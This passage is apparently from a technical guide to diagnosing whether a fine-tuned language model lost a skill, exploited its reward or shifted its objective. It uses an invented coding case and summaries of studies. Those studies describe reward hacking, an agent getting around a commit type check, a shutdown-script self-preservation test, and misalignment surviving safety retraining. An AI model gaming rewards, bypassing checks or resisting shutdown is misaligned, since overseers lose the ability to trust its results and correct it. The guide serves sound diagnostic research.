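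Suppose a developer gives capability loss a probability of 0.5 and needs 20 hours of retraining to check for it. Exploitation has a probability of 0.4 and takes 4 hours to check, and objective shift has a probability of 0.1 and takes 10 hours. Exploitation has the highest ratio of probability to checking time, so the developer checks for it first, even though capability loss is more likely. The expected time is then $4 + 0.6 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 10 = 17$ hours. Starting with capability loss would raise it to $20 + 0.5 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 10 = 23$ hours.

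Tests on language models rarely give clear results, so it also matters how well a test distinguishes between capability loss, reward exploitation and changed objectives. Even a test that is easy to run is useless if all three would produce the same result.

### The order of work

| Step | Result | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run both checkpoints through the same test, raise any length or turn limits, and read some outputs | The gap closes | Correct the test and stop |
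| | The gap remains | Go to step 2 |
| 2. Rescore saved training outputs with an independent grader | Proxy reward high, true reward low | Suspect exploitation, but still do step 3 |
| | Both high | Suspect a lost skill or a shifted objective; go to step 3 |
| 3. Try clear instructions, worked examples and repeated sampling on both checkpoints | The skill returns | Go to step 4 |
| | It doesn't return | Go to step 5 |
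| 4. Without retraining, remove the suspected loophole | The bad behaviour stops | Correct the reward |
| | It continues | Go to step 6 |
| 5. Briefly retrain a copy, alongside a model that never had the skill | The copy learns much faster | The skill was still there; go to step 4 |
| | It learns no faster | Treat the skill as lost |
| 6. Give the model unscored and unrelated tasks, changing one circumstance at a time | The same tendency keeps appearing | Treat it as an objective shift |
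| | No clear pattern | Suspect a mixture of causes, or a bug in the training code |

Most of these steps don't change the model's weights. To combine observations from before and after a change, Breese and Heckerman have to assume that the rest of the device still works as it did. That is reasonable if the developer has only changed a prompt, but retraining could alter anything in the model, so the developer retrains late in the process and only on a copy. Probes and other internal evidence are mainly worth the effort when steps 5 and 6 leave doubt about the diagnosis.

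Step 1 can save a lot of work. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a mathematics model that looked broken because the test cut off its reasoning after 512 tokens and used a loose rule to find the answer. With a longer limit, a strict rule and the separate reasoning stage switched off, it scored 90.5%, compared with 89.5% for its starting model. In another project, a search agent kept failing questions that needed several searches. Raising its limit to four turns added about 15 points on those questions, but training continued during that run, so the limit may not explain the whole gain.

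Step 6 is the hardest, because many motives can produce the same action. The protocol in *Model Incrimination* (2026) therefore begins by listing possible explanations. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives an example. The model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic type check to a software library and commit the change, but the library's many existing type errors blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model got around the check without fixing the errors.

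The investigators tested what each explanation predicted. If the model was avoiding a lot of work, it should use fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it believed the errors should stay, it should sometimes have advised someone else to leave them, but it never did. The investigators also let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after using a workaround, so they found no sign of concealment. They concluded that the model was avoiding work, but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They warned that the model might have suspected a test or misunderstood the choice.

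The same post lists ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have more ordinary explanations, such as confusion about instructions. This somewhat supports starting with a low probability of objective shift. But the examples were chosen to show that such behaviours can have ordinary explanations, and not all of the explanations rule out a shift. One explanation is that a Claude model had an overzealous drive to finish the user's task. If fine-tuning created that drive, it would be an objective shift in the sense used here.

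### Working through the coding case

Here are invented scores for the model that a developer trained to fix bugs:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | 62% | 91% |
| Hidden tests | 58% | 41% |
| Unrelated skills | 74% | 73% |

The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests has grown from 4 points to 50. This suggests exploitation, although ordinary mistakes can also leave a gap, and practice on small repairs may have damaged the model's ability to make larger ones. General damage is unlikely because the model's score on unrelated skills has held steady, but the model may still have lost this one skill. Based on these scores, the developer starts with probabilities of 0.5 for capability loss, 0.4 for proxy exploitation and 0.1 for objective shift. Another developer might reasonably put exploitation higher.

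Bayes' rule updates these probabilities after each test:

$$P(\text{cause} \mid \text{result}) = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{cause})\,P(\text{cause})}{\sum_{c} P(\text{result} \mid c)\,P(c)}$$

For each cause, the developer needs a likelihood, which is the probability of the result if that cause is the true one. The earlier table of predictions is a guide to which likelihoods should be high.

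The developer first adds an instruction to fix the underlying fault for all valid inputs and not to tailor the code to the tests. The hidden-test score returns to about 58%. The probability of this result is 0.7 if the model had been exploiting the tests and 0.5 if its objective had changed, since a model with a changed objective may still follow a direct instruction. For capability loss, the probability is 0.1. A prompt can't, by definition, restore a lost skill, but the score could have risen by luck or because the instruction revealed part of the solution.

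Next, the developer removes the instruction, along with the project's visible tests. Many of the model's earlier patches handled little beyond the inputs in those tests, and it now stops writing such patches. The estimated probability of this change is 0.8 if the model was exploiting the tests, because it no longer has any to aim at. The probability is 0.3 if the model can't find the real fault, since it might then write a different kind of bad patch, and 0.2 if its objective has shifted, since a shifted objective would usually persist.

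| | Capability loss | Proxy exploitation | Objective shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood that the instruction restores the score | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Probability after this result | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Likelihood that the behaviour stops without visible tests | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability after both results | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

For the first update, the three products are 0.05, 0.28 and 0.05. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives 0.13, 0.74 and 0.13.

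*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which tested Gemini with the shutdown script, uses the same logic informally. It counts the effect of clearer instructions as evidence against a drive for self-preservation. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, ambiguity is a reasonable explanation if a clarification stops an unsanctioned action, but broader misalignment is more likely if the action becomes more common when the model's goals conflict with its operators' goals.

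### How far to trust the 0.90

The likelihoods in the coding case are judgements, since nobody has measured how often a clear instruction restores the score of a model with each fault. The developer should therefore vary them and see how much the final probabilities change. If the instruction had included advice on finding bugs, a model with a damaged skill might recover 40% of the time instead of 10%. The final probability of capability loss would then rise from 0.06 to 0.20, and that of exploitation would fall to 0.76.

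The likelihoods also depend on which shifted objective the developer is considering. A model that aims to satisfy any check it can see would also stop writing narrow patches once the tests were gone. If the likelihood of that result under objective shift is raised from 0.2 to 0.8, the probability of objective shift rises from 0.04 to 0.14. Mentioning a human reviewer in the prompt, as suggested earlier, would help to show whether the model has this aim.

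Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that, once we know the cause, the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of the other. These two tests probably break that assumption, because telling a model not to tailor its code to the tests is a lot like removing the tests. Suppose that whenever the instruction works, removing the tests would also work for 90% of models with a lost skill, 95% of exploiting models and 80% of models with a shifted objective. The second result then barely changes the probabilities, and the probability of exploitation ends at 0.76 instead of 0.90.

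Rewording a test and counting the result as new evidence makes this mistake worse. The first result favours exploitation over capability loss by seven to one. If the developer tried three similar instructions and treated the results as independent, the ratio would become 343 to one with almost no new information.

A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes exactly one of the three causes is present, while failures in fine-tuning often occur together. Breese and Heckerman defend the assumption for devices, arguing that two parts seldom fail at once. But in CHERRL, for example, every model that hacked its reward also did worse on the skill it was being trained in. A probability of 0.90 for exploitation therefore doesn't mean that the skill is undamaged.

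A developer can account for combinations of faults by dividing up the drop in the score. This is simpler than assigning a probability to every combination, because there are eight, including no fault at all, and each needs its own likelihoods. If the instruction had brought the hidden-test score back only to 51%, it would have recovered 10 of the 17 lost points, leaving 7 unexplained. The developer could then correct the reward, measure again and diagnose whatever remained.

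The diagnosis can also be misleading if the list of causes leaves out the real one. If a bug in the training code did the damage, the probabilities of the three listed causes will still add up to one, and one of them may look convincing. Keeping some probability for "something else" is a useful reminder to check for other causes.

### A search agent and a legal model

Verma describes a real case that resembles the coding example. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Its reward was a correctness score plus a bonus for using the retrieved text, minus penalties for too many searches, repeated queries and malformed commands. The model could earn the bonus and avoid the penalties even when its answer was wrong.

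Average accuracy on held-out questions was about 26.8% at step 500. By step 1,000 it had fallen to 19.9%, even though the training reward stayed near 0.50. At about step 1,302 the answers became so long that they hit the length limit, and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again by step 1,416, which suggested that the cause was the reward rather than the length limit.

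That experiment makes the length limit an unlikely root cause, but doesn't by itself show that the reward was responsible. Another of Verma's runs rewarded only correctness and still collapsed by about step 600, while making many needless searches, so a collapse can happen without any bonus to exploit. The earlier fall in accuracy while the reward stayed high is better evidence of exploitation.

Verma's repair adds more. The new reward made the bonus and penalties depend on correctness:

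$$r = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1) \times (\text{bonus} - \text{penalties})$$

Here $F_1$ measures how well the answer matches the reference, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function used earlier for probes. The multiplier $F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when $F_1$ is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect match. Good search habits therefore earned no reward when the answer was completely wrong. Verma reports that the exploitation stopped and a run without this multiplier did worse. The repair could fail on a task so hard that the model almost never answers correctly.

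The accuracy figures may be noisy. Verma's early comparisons used about 36 questions from each dataset. If these two averages came from six sets of that size, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 8 points, slightly more than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. The figures also don't show whether the agent could still answer the questions it was now missing. Giving the step-1,000 checkpoint clearer instructions would have helped to answer that.

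A second case comes from *Better Call Reward*, in which Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately flawed reward that counted citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, and the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The fall in formatted answers accounts for the entire drop in accuracy, which otherwise looks like a severe loss of skill. A simple test could have separated the two explanations, but nobody ran it.

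When the model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. Sahoo and Shenk treat this as weak evidence that the skill survived, because it rests on only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of questions, the model answered five and got one right. The model also had little legal skill to lose, because its accuracy before training was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

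The reward favored responses longer than the 256-token limit allowed, and most responses grew until they reached it. Answers may be missing because the model learned to avoid committing to one or because the limit cut them off. Sahoo and Shenk note that testing the trained model with a higher limit would separate these explanations, but leave that test for future work. The model was exploiting its reward in either case, so the reward needs correcting. If the model does give answers under a higher limit, the developer could also use it with that limit while training a better one.

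### Replaying old data or restoring weights

A repair is also an experiment, because each diagnosis predicts which repairs should work. The developer needs a comparison run that trains for just as long without the repair, and enough runs to tell a real improvement from chance. Verma uses a standard formula for the number of runs of each version:

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

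Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the difference the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting. If $\sigma$ is 5 points, detecting a 5-point improvement takes about 16 runs of each version, and detecting a 2-point improvement takes nearly 100. Detecting the 17-point drop in the coding case would take only two runs of each version, though that is too few to estimate $\sigma$.

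If the diagnosis is capability loss, the natural repair is to replay old training data. *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) reports that replay raised a model's science score from 56.0% to 66.2% after later training had lowered it. The model's tool-use score fell from 67.7% to 66.3%, but this score varied by about that much between runs, so the drop may be noise.

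As with brief retraining, how quickly the skill recovers is better evidence of whether it was lost or hidden than the fact that it recovers. The comparison run without replay also matters, because Palit and colleagues saw some old facts return without any replay.

The age of the damage can affect how quickly replay works. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but could still interpret them in context for orders of magnitude more training. The time to suppress a rule was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time to lose its internal representation was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate should therefore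 double the first time and quadruple the second. The researchers saw a similar pattern in a model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

If this holds for larger models, replay should restore the skill quickly if it starts soon after the skill disappears from the model's outputs, and more slowly if it starts much later. A developer can check this by starting replay from several saved checkpoints, using the same data each time.

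Restoring old weights is faster but harder to interpret. Restoring all of them recreates the earlier checkpoint, which doesn't help identify the cause. Restoring only some can do harm, because the others have adapted to the change. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) studied the part of a model that turns its final activations into token probabilities. Resetting the weights there for tokens that never appeared in the fine-tuning data made the forgetting worse, and the harm grew with longer fine-tuning. Moving all the model's weights the same fraction of the way back was the only edit tested that avoided severe damage. If restoring a few weights fails to bring back a skill, that is therefore poor evidence that the skill is gone.

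### Correcting the reward

In the coding case, the developer would write new tests, keep them hidden from the model and train again from the earlier checkpoint. This would show whether the old reward was needed to produce the failure. Training from the damaged model instead would show whether the new tests can undo the damage.

| Result of the new run | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The hidden-test score rises and the narrow patches don't return | The old reward caused most of the failure |
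| The hidden-test score falls and the model uses a new trick | The new reward has a flaw too |
| The hidden-test score falls and the patches are honest but faulty | Training is damaging the skill |
| The hidden-test score rises, but the model misbehaves on other tasks | Something besides the old reward is shifting the model's objective |

The developer has to compare the two runs' scores on hidden tests that neither run used for training. Otherwise a higher score might only mean that the model had learned to pass the new tests.

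A correct diagnosis of reward exploitation can look wrong if the model finds new exploits after the repair. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a reward model by retraining it on examples of the exploits that a model had found. When the researchers trained with the new reward model, its scores kept rising while an independent score rose and then fell, just as before, but most of the exploits were different. A developer who looked only at the independent score might have wrongly concluded that exploitation wasn't the problem.

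The new run should also last at least as long as the original run took to go wrong, because a corrected reward that works for 300 steps may still fail at step 1,000. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested repaired rewards by training new agents from scratch in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. The agents did nearly as well as possible in all three, but in the glucose simulation their performance got worse when training went on for much longer than it had during the reward repair.

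### Retraining on good behaviour

Developers often respond to an objective shift by fine-tuning the model on examples of good behaviour. If the model then behaves well, the repair has helped, but this is weak evidence that its objective had changed, because good examples can also discourage an exploit or teach a missing skill. Developers should check whether the improvement extends to tasks unlike the new examples.

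The improvement may also be incomplete. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models' average rating of their own harmfulness rose from 0.043 to 0.525 after harmful fine-tuning and fell to 0.187 after retraining on good data. These are only self-ratings, but in other experiments misbehaviour survived this kind of repair.

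In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. Afterwards, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they asked for answers in a format that resembled the code training, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, though only 0.41%, or roughly ten answers in 2,400.

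Mixing harmless answers into the harmful training data left much more misalignment. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o looked normal on the usual questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time in the code-like format. The format also brought out harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code.

Dubiński and colleagues' results also weaken one of the original controls for emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code that users had requested for a class seemed harmless. When questions had a similar educational framing, GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code gave almost none. GPT-4o showed no clear effect.

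Inoculation prompting, which presents the bad behaviour as acceptable during training, had a similar weakness. Prompts resembling the training prompt could bring the misbehaviour back, sometimes even when they asked for the opposite behaviour. The effect was usually weaker when the model had written its own training answers or when those answers included reasoning. Both conditions are common in reinforcement learning, but all these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. The closest evidence from reinforcement learning comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues' coding model, which kept up to 70% of its misbehaviour on some agentic tests after safety training removed it from chats.

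A developer can use the training data to build tests for the contexts that bring the misbehaviour back, which an outsider would struggle to guess. For the coding model, the developer can ask about unrelated subjects in the layout of a bug-fixing task, with a project folder, a failing test and the same system prompt. The developer also needs to put the same questions to the starting checkpoint and a matched control.
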